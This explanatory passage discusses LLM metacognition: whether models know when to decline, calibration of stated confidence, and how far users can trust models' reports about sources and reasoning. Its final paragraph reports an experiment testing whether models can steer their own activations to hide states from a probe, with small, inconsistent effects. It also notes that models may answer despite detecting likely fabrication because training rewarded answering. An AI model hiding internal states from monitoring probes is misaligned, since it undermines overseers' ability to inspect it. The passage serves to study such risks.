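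A language model doesn't need privileged access to its own knowledge to decide when to answer. It could use an estimate based on how hard the question is, if that were accurate enough, and a separate program could supply the estimate. But the model also has to act on the estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which is judging what one knows, from control, which is acting on that judgement. A model may detect that it is probably about to make something up and still answer, perhaps because its training rewarded answering.

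Training can improve a model's control over when it answers, provided it has some indication of whether it is right. Cheang and colleagues trained models to decline questions they had got wrong and answer those they had got right. The models then declined 82 per cent of the questions to which they had invented answers, but only 33 per cent of those where a learned association had misled them. Even after such training, a model will probably still answer 1412 when asked about the village church.

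### Speaking responsibly and being believed

If people should assert only what they know, they need some way of telling what they know. A talking thermometer that is always right never breaks this rule, but it isn't following the rule either, because it would still announce a temperature if it were faulty. A responsible speaker who was unsure would say less or add "I think".

A speaker's "I'm sure" could match how often she is right or how settled her own mind is. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) calls these factual and faithful calibration, and reports that training can improve the second without harming the first. The two can differ when a model consistently makes the same error. A model that always gives the same wrong date for the church would be faithful if it said it was certain, but it would mislead the listener,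 as would a person who sincerely repeated the date from the guidebook.

A listener can trust a source that can't assess itself, if she or someone else has tested it. People trust thermometers on this basis, and the surgeon could trust Truetemp. But a test record shows only how often a source is right in general. If a model is right nine times in ten, its user would still like to know whether the answer in front of her is one of the wrong ones. She can better judge this if the model says "I'm not sure" when it is more likely to be wrong, provided that someone has checked that it does. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that reports when the evidence conflicts or key information is missing, and passes the case to a doctor.

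A model's reports about its sources can help in a similar way. If a company has just changed its refund policy and a model is given the new document, an employee may want to know whether the model's answer came from that document or from something it learned earlier. She can often check by reading the document, but if it is five hundred pages long, she probably won't. She then has to rely on the model's report, and Afendulev and colleagues didn't test how accurate such reports are in ordinary use.

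Privileged access matters most for claims that nobody can check from outside, such as a model's account of how it reached a decision. Trusting such a claim requires some reason to think it comes from the process it describes, so Atkinson and colleagues looked for signs of grounding inside the network. Such access could also make a model less trustworthy if it let the model control its own states and so hide them from a probe. Aoki and colleagues tested this by having four models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times, with a score after each repetition that secretly depended on their activations. The models were supposed to raise the score without changing a word. A few had some success in some conditions, but the effects were small and inconsistent.
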